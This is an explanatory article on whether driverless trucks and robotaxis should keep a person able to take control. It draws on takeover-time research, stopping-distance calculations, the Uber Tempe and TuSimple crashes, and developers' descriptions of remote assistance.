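# Human-in-the-loop requirements for driverless trucks and shared vehicles

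## What it means to require a person who can take control

A human-in-the-loop requirement for driverless vehicles is a rule that a person must be able to take control of a truck, taxi or shuttle that ordinarily drives itself. Depending on the rule, the person sits in the vehicle or works remotely. Companies that build these vehicles want to run them with no one in the driver's seat, because a driver is one of the largest costs of moving freight or passengers and can work only limited hours. Unions, some lawmakers and some researchers want to keep a person within reach of the controls, mainly for emergencies.

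The dispute concerns vehicles already on the road. Aurora Innovation, based in Pittsburgh, runs freight trucks with nobody behind the wheel, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in cars with an empty driver's seat. In August 2026 Aurora and its competitor Kodiak AI received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks. Days earlier the Teamsters union, which represents many American truck drivers, had sued to have the rules behind those permits repealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. A House transportation bill released in May 2026 would require an operator aboard automated commercial vehicles that mainly carry minors or hazardous materials, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*.

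### Levels of automation and the fallback

The standard terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its scale runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5, where a vehicle can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. A truck driving the roughly 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso shows what the levels mean in practice. Aurora added this trip to its driverless routes in late 2025, as FreightWaves reported in *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*.

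At Level 1 the truck helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. The driver may let it hold its lane and following distance for hours on the interstate, but must watch the road constantly and correct any mistake at once. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, performs the entire driving task while engaged. An ADS at Level 3 or 4 works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. The El Paso truck's domain might include the interstates and a few miles of local road at each end, by day and night, in moderate rain but not in a dust storm.

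Suppose a dust storm does blow up west of Odessa. The response is called the fallback, and with a Level 3 ADS a person performs it. The system issues a request to take over to a driver who, until then, was free to look away from the road. The takeover time runs from that request, or from the appearance of a visible hazard, to the driver's first effective control input. The time budget is how long the truck has before it hits something or crosses the boundary of its domain. A handover works only if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second, so a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels close to 480 feet before making an effective control input.

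A Level 4 ADS must perform its own fallback by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked on the shoulder, without human help. Level 4 therefore has no built-in requirement for a human, while Level 3 does. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking companies, made the same distinction in a 2023 request for comments. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety* (2023), the agency saw no need to revise its rules for Levels 0 to 3, because those levels already require a licensed driver behind the wheel. It asked about Levels 4 and 5, where nobody expects a human to intervene.

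A level describes how a developer designed a vehicle, but does not show that the design works. A truck that has reached a minimal risk condition may also still be in some danger, for example if it has stopped on a narrow shoulder in blowing dust. FMCSA noted that when a Level 4 truck reaches the limit of its domain, a human driver may have to control it directly if it is to go any further. The El Paso truck may therefore need a driver to finish its trip, even if it can stop without one.

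A Level 4 truck already has a fallback, so a law that requires a person able to take control adds a second. The developer will usually have made a safety case, a structured and documented argument backed by evidence, that the first is good enough. Supporters of the law can reply, correctly in general, that safety engineering relies on spare fallbacks, but a spare is worth having only if it works when the first one fails. The value of the requirement therefore depends largely on what the person would be there to do.

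### Who the person is, and what the person is for

An onboard operator is a person inside the vehicle who can take control. During testing, companies call this person a safety driver. A remote driver sits elsewhere and steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a data link. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. According to FMCSA, assistants step in when needed and may also talk to police and first responders, but they do not operate the steering, throttle or lights. A dispatcher assigns loads and follows the trip but has no part in the driving. The oversight ratio is the number of vehicles one remote worker is responsible for at a time. For an onboard operator that number is always one, which largely explains the cost of an onboard requirement.

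A person in the cab is not necessarily able to take control of the truck. In late 2025, Aurora had five driverless trucks regularly delivering freight. Trucking Dive reported that Paccar, a truck manufacturer, had asked for an observer because of concern over prototype parts. Aurora still called the operation driverless. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised that its next trucks would run without this "partner-requested observer". A statute that requires only that a person be aboard would leave unclear whether such an observer is enough.

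The work itself falls into three jobs, which differ above all in how much time they allow.

The most urgent task is catching a failure. The El Paso truck comes over a rise, and a jackknifed trailer blocks the lane. The ADS does not detect the trailer, so it issues no takeover request. A person can help only if they are already watching the road, notice that the truck is not slowing, and brake within a few seconds.

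Resolving confusion is slower work. For example, a road crew near Pecos may have set out cones that contradict the lane markings, or an officer may be waving traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The truck slows or stops because the ADS cannot choose a path. Someone then has to look at the scene and confirm what the truck should do, which may take seconds or minutes. The delay costs money and annoys other road users, but in most such cases the truck is not about to hit anything.

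Drivers also do physical work at the roadside. When a tire fails, someone has to set out warnings for other traffic, look at the damage and check the load. In a full roadside inspection, as FMCSA pointed out, the driver normally talks to the officer and helps test the brakes, the lights and the movement of the fifth wheel, the coupling that joins tractor and trailer. After a crash, firefighters need to know what the truck is carrying, and they may have to find out whether the ADS is still active, switch it off and move the vehicle. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes federal work on procedures for these situations and a review of hazardous-materials rules on shipping papers and emergency information for trucks with no one aboard. Technology can do some of these tasks. The House bill, for example, would require automated trucks that break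 down to give nearby road users a visual or digital hazard alert.

Not every role can do every job:

| Role | Catching a failure | Resolving confusion | Roadside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard operator | Possible, if already watching | Yes, by driving | Yes |
| Remote driver | Only if already watching, over a fast and reliable link | Yes, by driving | No, but can talk to responders |
| Remote assistant | No direct control | Yes, by advice | No, but can talk to responders |
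| Dispatcher | No | No | Can send a mechanic or tow truck |

A rule written for emergencies is mostly meant to catch failures, and only an onboard operator seems clearly useful for that. Even an onboard operator is useful only if already watching, a condition researchers were debating well before any company ran trucks with an empty cab.

### The aircraft comparison

"People must retain control of autonomous vehicles", a 2018 commentary in *Nature* by Ashley Nunes, Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, argued for lasting human control. According to MIT News's summary, they objected that legislation did not sufficiently account for the risks of operating such vehicles.

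They argued that deep-learning systems are inherently unpredictable, because past training shapes their decisions in ways that even a designer cannot fully trace. Cars from different manufacturers might react differently to the same emergency, one swerving and another braking hard. Rare events, such as a truck tipping over in the wind, are difficult to train for, and no law specified how much training was enough. They therefore concluded that "some form of human intervention will always be required", and that driverless cars should be treated much like aircraft, which are highly automated but still have people in charge. They also wanted advanced interfaces that would explain a vehicle's behavior to its users.

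The commentary drew a quick response on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, hosted at Bielefeld University. Jackson (2018), in *Nature article on driverless cars*, quoted the central passage and used its comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that experience with autopilots suggests reliable human oversight is not possible. Critical situations arise much faster in cars than in aircraft, he argued, and people cannot maintain the constant awareness and readiness that a supervisor would need. He thought remote oversight of several vehicles at once would be harder still.

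Ladkin (2018), in the same thread, objected that the three MIT researchers had recommended human supervisory control without addressing its "known and unsolved issues". An advocate of full automation could therefore answer that keeping people in control leads to a worse result than leaving them out. Ladkin said he did not hold this view and only wanted it debated. He also called the comparison with aviation apples and oranges, since driverless cars depend on deep neural networks and commercial aircraft systems avoid them. That difference weakens aviation as a precedent, but it hardly helps the case for full automation, because a less predictable machine would seem to need more supervision. In an earlier message, which Jackson quoted, Ladkin had argued that the commentary was too mild. The gap was in engineering as much as in law, since nobody could say how much training a network needed or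 provide reliable criteria for assessing it.

The proposed interfaces also had problems. In *Nature article on driverless cars*, Graydon (2018) replied to Tom Ferrell, another member of the list, who had pointed out that these vehicles combine their sensor data far faster than any operator could follow. A display explaining the process would distract the person meant to be watching the road.

Two years before the commentary, Baruch (2016), in *Steer driverless cars towards full automation*, had already described the trouble with idle supervisors and drawn the opposite lesson from aviation. Some aircraft could already fly from runway to runway, he wrote, but airlines generally left the capability unused because pilots with no role in the flight grow bored, turn to other things and are then unprepared to take over. He argued that "people must either drive a car or be driven by it." His example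 was Joshua Brown, who was formally in charge of his Tesla but died when it ran into the side of an articulated truck in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. Baruch preferred redundancy inside the machine to a human fallback. He operated a robotic telescope 3,000 kilometres from its British base in which every crucial flow of information ran in four copies, so that the system could isolate a faulty one by polling the rest. He suggested that a car built that way would at least have slowed down when its sensors disagreed.

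Bishop (2018), also in *Nature article on driverless cars*, took the opposite view to Baruch and proposed that drivers should always drive, while automation only warns them and perhaps brakes if they ignore the warning. Both reject an arrangement in which the machine drives and the person waits to take over.

These are the opinions of engineers and scientists, some written hastily by email, rather than experimental evidence, and how badly an idle supervisor performs has to be measured. The objections count against relying on a person to catch a failure within seconds, but they have little force against a remote assistant who advises a stopped car or a mechanic who drives out to a broken-down truck. The phrase "some form of human intervention" is broad enough to include both of those people, and if it is read that way, the MIT researchers' prediction has held up rather well.

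### Driverless operation in late 2026

Nunes, Reimer and Coughlin also pointed out in 2018 that tests still had safety drivers, even though developers and regulators talked of full automation. This part of their case is weaker now that commercial services run without safety drivers.

Robotaxis are much further along than trucks. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) calls Waymo the clear leader in the United States. The company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of that year (Stumpf, 2026) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the plans. Waymo says little about its fleet sizes, as Herger (2026) noted in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, but the post passes on Bloomberg's estimates by city: more than 1,200 cars in San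 Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in some of the newer markets. The service covered 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September and 15 by late October, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026).

Ridership is easier to measure, at least in California, where companies report to the state's utilities commission. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

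Driverless trucks still number in the hundreds at most. Aurora (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it had put a second fleet on the road without a person behind the wheel and expected to end the year with 200 driverless trucks in operation. Kodiak had not begun driverless long-haul service as of September, but it described its safety case as 93% complete and planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Volvo Autonomous Solutions, whose trucks use Aurora's system, still has safety drivers aboard and plans to remove them in the first quarter of 2027. It expects to have more than 300 autonomous trucks on American highways by the end of that year, Trucking Dive reported. In California, where the Teamsters are suing, a truck developer must first test with a driver in the cab.

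## How well a person in the vehicle can take over

Researchers have timed how fast a person at the wheel of an automated vehicle can take control in well over a hundred experiments. They know much less about whether someone who has sat idle for hours is still watching the road, which probably matters more than how fast they can take over.

### From alert to control

Suppose the El Paso truck sounds an alert while its operator is reading a tablet. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the response into stages. The operator perceives the alert, works out what it means, chooses what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. In simulator tests, drivers tend to look up within a second and touch the wheel within two. An operator who does this has seen the road for only about a second by the time they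 touch the wheel, and may not yet know what is wrong, how fast the truck is closing on the vehicle ahead or whether the next lane is free.

Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that drivers get their hands and feet ready in about the same time whatever the scenario. The review therefore counts a takeover as complete only when the driver makes the first conscious input. Researchers generally identify this input by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel, since smaller movements mostly just steady the vehicle. Measuring only the time until drivers have their hands on the wheel would count them as in control too early.

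The risk of a collision can still rise after that first input. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031, the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if both vehicles hold their speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

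Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and braking takes time to work, so the takeovers did not necessarily cause this danger. But a time budget still has to cover the second or so in which the margin keeps shrinking.

When a system fails without an alert, the operator also has to notice the hazard by eye. Wang and Zhou model braking as a response to looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. At 65 miles per hour, a stopped trailer looms half as strongly at 200 metres as at 100 metres. Even an attentive operator may therefore not respond as soon as the trailer is visible, especially if they expect the truck to brake by itself.

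### Takeover times in experiments

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tasks. Participants who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20.

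People take over more slowly when the situation is less urgent. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when a collision was no more than eight seconds away or the experimenter had asked for the fastest possible response, and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects motivation as much as ability, since a driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat. Other delays look more like limits on ability. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, and having no alert added 0.58 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, while age made no consistent difference.

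The effect of practice suggests that training could help, but also that the average take-over times are shorter than they would be in real use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, whereas an operator on a reliable truck might face their first emergency after months of uneventful driving. The averages also exclude participants who never reacted. Collisions depend on the slowest responses, including those of people who have fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

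*Take over!*, a 2013 study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, examined how well people drive after taking over. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at a simulated 120 kilometres per hour (about 75 miles per hour), told them that the automation was flawless, and gave them a demanding visual task on a tablet. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a crash that blocked it. An alert sounded five seconds before impact for half of the participants and seven seconds before for the other half. A control group met the same scene while driving manually.

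The distracted drivers braked after 2.06 seconds on average with the five-second budget and after 3.10 seconds with the seven-second one. That left them roughly three or four seconds to avoid the crash, but only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot. In the five-second group, three people made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

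Peak acceleration, which shows how hard a driver brakes or swerves, averaged 0.69 g in the five-second group and 0.58 g in the seven-second group, compared with 0.29 g and 0.18 g for the manual drivers. The difference between the two distracted groups was not statistically significant, so the two extra seconds did not clearly make drivers react more gently. Only 28 distracted drivers were left in the analysis, but the result is worrying for trucks. A loaded tractor-trailer can tip over at a sideways acceleration of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 g, so it may roll in a swerve that would leave a car upright.

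Takeover times vary very widely when drivers are under no time pressure. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the system until it asked them to take over in a non-emergency. They drove at 70 miles per hour and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Takeovers were slower and varied more when people had been reading. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that having no time pressure added a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing.

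Eriksson and Stanton warned designers that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from research on emergencies, could turn a routine handover into a stressed one in which drivers brake harshly or swerve unnecessarily. Liang and colleagues add that very long lead times have drawbacks too, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm or lose alertness. They propose adapting the lead time to the driver by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. This would help with a planned exit from the interstate, but no interface can extend the time available once a jackknifed trailer is in view.

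Newer experiments pay more attention to the quality of takeovers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) covers 513 simulated takeovers by 57 drivers, recorded from 30 seconds before each request until the driver completed a lane change. It combines reaction times with objective measures of the maneuver and the drivers' own ratings.

There is much less evidence on professional truck drivers than on car drivers. Zhang and colleagues cite a truck-platooning experiment, led by Zhang, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the takeover request. Experience may well improve a trucker's maneuver after taking over, but it can do little to change where the driver's arms are when the alert sounds.

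Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and simulators differ from real driving in ways that may affect response times. Participants know that a crash cannot hurt them, which may make them slower than they would be on a road. They also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen soon, which may make them faster. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, a request came every 30 to 45 seconds. Participants do not have to sit through eight uneventful hours, as someone on a night run might.

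### What a few seconds mean for a truck

At 65 miles per hour, or about 29 metres a second, a truck's stopping distance is the distance it travels during the takeover plus the distance it needs to brake:

*d = vt + v²/2a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the takeover time and *a* is the deceleration. Federal brake rules require most new tractors pulling a loaded trailer to stop from 60 miles per hour within 250 feet on dry pavement. This implies an average deceleration of about 4.7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the braking distance from 65 miles per hour is about 90 metres.

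| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 90 m | 119 m (390 ft) |
| 3 seconds | 87 m | 90 m | 177 m (580 ft) |
| 7 seconds | 203 m | 90 m | 293 m (960 ft) |

If the El Paso truck comes over the rise with the jackknifed trailer 150 metres ahead, the operator has to brake within about two seconds to stop in time. An operator who brakes after one second stops with about 30 metres to spare, and one who brakes after three hits the trailer at about 35 miles per hour. The truck reaches the trailer after five seconds, so an operator who takes seven hits it without braking.

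The 2.25-second average from urgent experiments is slightly over that limit, and the truck would hit the trailer at about 15 miles per hour. Braking late still helps because slowing from 65 to 35 miles per hour removes about 70% of the truck's kinetic energy. A wet road or worn brakes would make every result worse.

### Why watchers stop watching

These times apply only when something gets the operator's attention. A silent failure gives no warning, so the operator has to notice it unaided, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

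In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in even steps and report its occasional double jumps. The participants were awake and knew exactly what to look for, but they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour session.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, applied findings of this kind to industrial control rooms in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then expect the same people to monitor the machine and deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. Meanwhile, the operator loses practice at the manual skills needed in an emergency. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention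 on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

After the Tempe crash described below, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reviewed later research that supports this. It cited evidence from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to watch a more reliable system less attentively. The NTSB called humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, though it noted that complacency is lower in simple tasks.

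Safety can improve even as the operator becomes less attentive, if the system needs help less often. Suppose an early system needs the operator to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the operator succeeds 99 times out of 100. One failure gets through every 100,000 miles. Suppose a better system needs intervention once every 100,000 miles, which is about once a year for a long-haul driver, and its bored operator succeeds only half the time. One failure then gets through every 200,000 miles. In this invented example, successful interventions fall from 990 per million miles to five, which shows why an operator can be indispensable during early testing and add little later.

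### Two crashes with an operator aboard

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's ADS was driving a modified Volvo SUV, with one operator in the driver's seat. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for performance a few months earlier. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the vehicle's data and an inward-facing camera:

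| Time to impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down as the SUV leaves a curve and the view opens |
| 1.2 s | Recognizes an imminent collision, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
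| About 1 s | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Steers left at 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after | Off | Brakes |

The operator steered about a second after she looked up, which compares well with the experiments. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced the impact.

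About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. An equally quick response to an alert at first detection would have fallen just inside the 3.5 seconds that the NTSB calculated for a full stop. But the ADS gave no such alert because it had not recognized the danger.

Uber had also weakened the other defenses. Its engineers programmed the ADS to delay hard braking for a second for fear of false alarms, and counted on the operator to act in the meantime. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system working. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This supports Baruch's case for redundancy in the vehicle itself,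 though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The TuSimple crash put different demands on the operator. On April 6, 2022, one of the company's trucks was traveling on Interstate 10 in Tucson with a safety driver and an engineer aboard. They tried to engage the ADS before its computer had initialized. According to an internal company report cited in the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. It veered across the highway at 65 miles per hour and hit a concrete barrier.

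TuSimple told regulators that the driver took over the steering to counter the turn and prevented a crash, though the left front of the truck still touched the barrier, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). The company reported a scuffed tire and a damaged radar unit, and nobody was hurt. The correction may have made the impact milder, but it came too late to keep the truck off the barrier. Highway lanes are usually about 12 feet wide, so a truck moving sideways at only 6 feet per second crosses one in two seconds.

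The Tempe operator had time to take over but was not watching, while the Tucson driver, who had just tried to engage the system and was presumably alert, had very little time. Taking over also requires controls that override the computer, and these may have failed in Tucson. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that safety drivers had previously complained that turning the wheel did not always shut off the system. TuSimple replied that it reviewed the concerns its employees raised.

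TuSimple at first blamed the crash on human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the truck should never have accepted a command even a few hundredths of a second old, nor turned so sharply at highway speed. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later accepted that its computer and the safety driver were both responsible. TuSimple changed the software so that nobody could engage the ADS unless it was fully working. TuSimple (2023) announced that FMCSA had closed its investigation without a penalty.

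### Training, cameras and second operators

The best evidence in favor of onboard operators comes from real test cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with company averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled. The test-car drivers were probably trained safety drivers whose only job was to watch, while many simulator participants had a tablet or a newspaper, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a real road from the effects of training and attention. These reaction times are also usually measured from an alert or a visible event, so they are weak evidence of how often a driver misses a failure altogether.

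Training alone did not prevent the Tempe crash. Uber's program lasted at least three weeks and included exercises with motorized dummies that stepped into the road. The company told operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But the NTSB found that the operator in the crash had spent 34% of her driving time looking down toward the center console, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. Supervisors could have seen this in camera recordings but rarely checked them. From April 2017 to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and fired nine.

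After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away for several seconds, alert the operator at once and notify a supervisor. Such a camera would very likely have caught the Tempe operator long before the crash, since she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before it. The cameras are less useful when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

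Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system for hands-free driving, uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. The NTSB has investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. These crashes show that a monitored driver can still miss a stopped vehicle, though they can't tell us how many other crashes the cameras prevented.

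Uber also went back to two operators per car. It had removed the second one about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. The NTSB thought this had deprived the driver of both a backup observer and a reminder to do the job. A second operator who sees the driver streaming television can object immediately, which is probably more useful than any gain in reaction time.

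Having a second operator brings its own difficulties. At TuSimple, an engineer in the right-hand seat watched a display of the truck's next planned maneuver. FreightWaves' *'That guy was nuts!'* quotes the company's account of early tests, in which engineers would yell at the driver that the truck was about to change lanes. TuSimple replaced the yelling with a recorded voice that announced lane changes and new speed limits. The truck that hit the barrier in Tucson had two people aboard, and both took part in the failed attempt to engage the system.

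These measures make sense while a company is testing an immature system. The company closely monitors the person supervising the system, keeps shifts short and sometimes pays a second person. A law that only required one person in the cab of a commercial truck, perhaps for a full working day, would provide little of this benefit unless it also required these measures.

### Which emergencies a person can rescue

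People do best when the truck gives plenty of warning. If it detects a failing sensor or a dust storm ahead and can keep driving safely for a while, an operator who is awake can usually take over. Zhang and colleagues summarize one earlier review in which ten seconds was judged adequate and another in which anything under seven was judged too short for a fully distracted driver. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took far longer, so the truck still needs a Level 4 fallback in case nobody responds in time. In these cases the operator can prevent an awkward stop on the shoulder or finish the trip, but is seldom the only safeguard against a crash.

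The operator matters most when the ADS misses something and does not detect its own error. On a straight road in daylight, a stopped trailer may be visible from 300 metres, which gives an attentive operator about seven seconds to notice that the truck is not slowing and start to brake. The operator may also have time to correct a gradual drift out of the lane. Operators can save lives in these situations, but only if they are still watching after what may have been months without a failure.

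Even a good operator can do little in less than about two seconds. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, or the truck itself suddenly steers sharply, the operator may have time to soften an impact but seldom to avoid it. Protecting against these events requires automatic braking, limits on steering commands and backup systems that act without waiting for a person. A remote driver would have even less time, because the video and commands have to cross a data link.

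## What a person can do from a distance

The data link between a vehicle and a remote worker adds a delay of a fraction of a second, which matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Much of the public information about this work comes from replies that Aurora (2026) and six other developers sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked them in February 2026 what their remote staff could do.

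### A request for advice

Suppose the El Paso truck reaches the cones near Pecos that conflict with the lane markings. Its sensors detect the cones, but its software can't identify a path with enough confidence, so the truck slows or stops. It then sends a request to a remote assistance specialist at Aurora's office in Coppell, Texas, or in Pittsburgh.

The information a worker receives varies by company. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the worker can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up and see its planned next move. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi developer, send a proposed plan, which the worker can approve or replace. The specialist helping the El Paso truck might suggest following the cones. The truck checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and acts on it, in Aurora's words, "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely."

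The specialist has decided only what the cones mean. The truck decides when to stop, whether to accept the suggestion, and how to steer and brake. It must also avoid hitting a road worker who steps out from behind the cones.

If nobody answers, Aurora expects the truck to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving after losing the connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. As long as the ADS works, losing the connection therefore delays the trip and may leave the vehicle parked somewhere awkward.

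### A request for a driver

In May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end street in Houston and needed help getting out. A remote worker drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

The request probably began much like the truck's. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence, based on expert interviews. The vehicle alerts a remote worker while bringing itself to a minimal risk condition. The worker connects, assesses the scene, and decides whether to drive the vehicle or advise it. A remote driver usually takes over while the vehicle is stopped, hands control back once it can continue on its own, and watches it for a while before disconnecting.

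In remote driving, the vehicle sends video to a driver elsewhere, who sends commands back. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the University of Luxembourg around a Kia Soul. A camera filmed the road, an onboard computer compressed the video, and a 5G phone sent it to a wide curved monitor. The driver turned a steering wheel and pressed pedals, and the car's electronic controls carried out the commands.

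A remote driver makes the safety-critical decisions. They choose the path and speed, judge whether a gap is wide enough and decide when to brake, using only what the cameras and microphones pick up. If the link drops, the vehicle has to stop itself, possibly in the same situation that its automated driving system could not handle.

Tesla reduces this risk by limiting the car's speed. It told Markey that a remote worker can take control only when the car is stopped and the system has checked the connection, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. A car can stop from that speed in about two metres.

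### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

The distance a vehicle covers before a remote command takes effect is

*d = v × (link delay + reaction time)*

where *v* is the speed. The link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the worker plus the time the command takes to get back.

Testouri and colleagues measured the video delay by filming a running clock next to its image on the remote driver's monitor. The picture arrived 202 milliseconds late on average, with individual readings from about 150 to more than 300, accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. A command and its acknowledgment took 47 milliseconds round trip, so the command alone took about 23. The total link delay was therefore about 225 milliseconds, most of it spent capturing, compressing, sending and displaying the video. The team used a consumer phone and ordinary streaming software, so a commercial system could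 well be faster.

The table adds this link delay to two average reaction times from the previous section, 1.14 seconds for drivers of test cars and 2.25 seconds in experiments that required an urgent response. The last row uses an assumed total of five seconds for a worker who was not watching.

| Remote worker | Total delay | At 30 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link delay alone | 0.225 s | 3 m (10 ft) | 7 m (21 ft) |
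| Reacts as fast as a test-car driver | 1.37 s | 18 m (60 ft) | 40 m (130 ft) |
| Reacts at the urgent-experiment average | 2.48 s | 33 m (109 ft) | 72 m (236 ft) |
| Joins after an alert | 5 s | 67 m (220 ft) | 145 m (477 ft) |

The truck then needs about 90 metres to brake from 65 mph. If the jackknifed trailer is 150 metres ahead, a remote driver who reacts as fast as a test-car driver stops about 20 metres short of it. A remote driver with the 2.25-second reaction time hits the trailer at about 23 mph, while a person in the cab with the same reaction time hits it at about 15 mph. If a worker joins after an alert, the truck is already reaching the trailer when the worker sends the command to brake.

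A steady link delay of a quarter of a second is therefore a fairly small handicap. The greater problem is that the worker is probably not watching. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote in the company's letter to Markey that remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle and that their work isn't designed for "real-time collision avoidance." An ADS that fails to detect the trailer will not send a request for help either.

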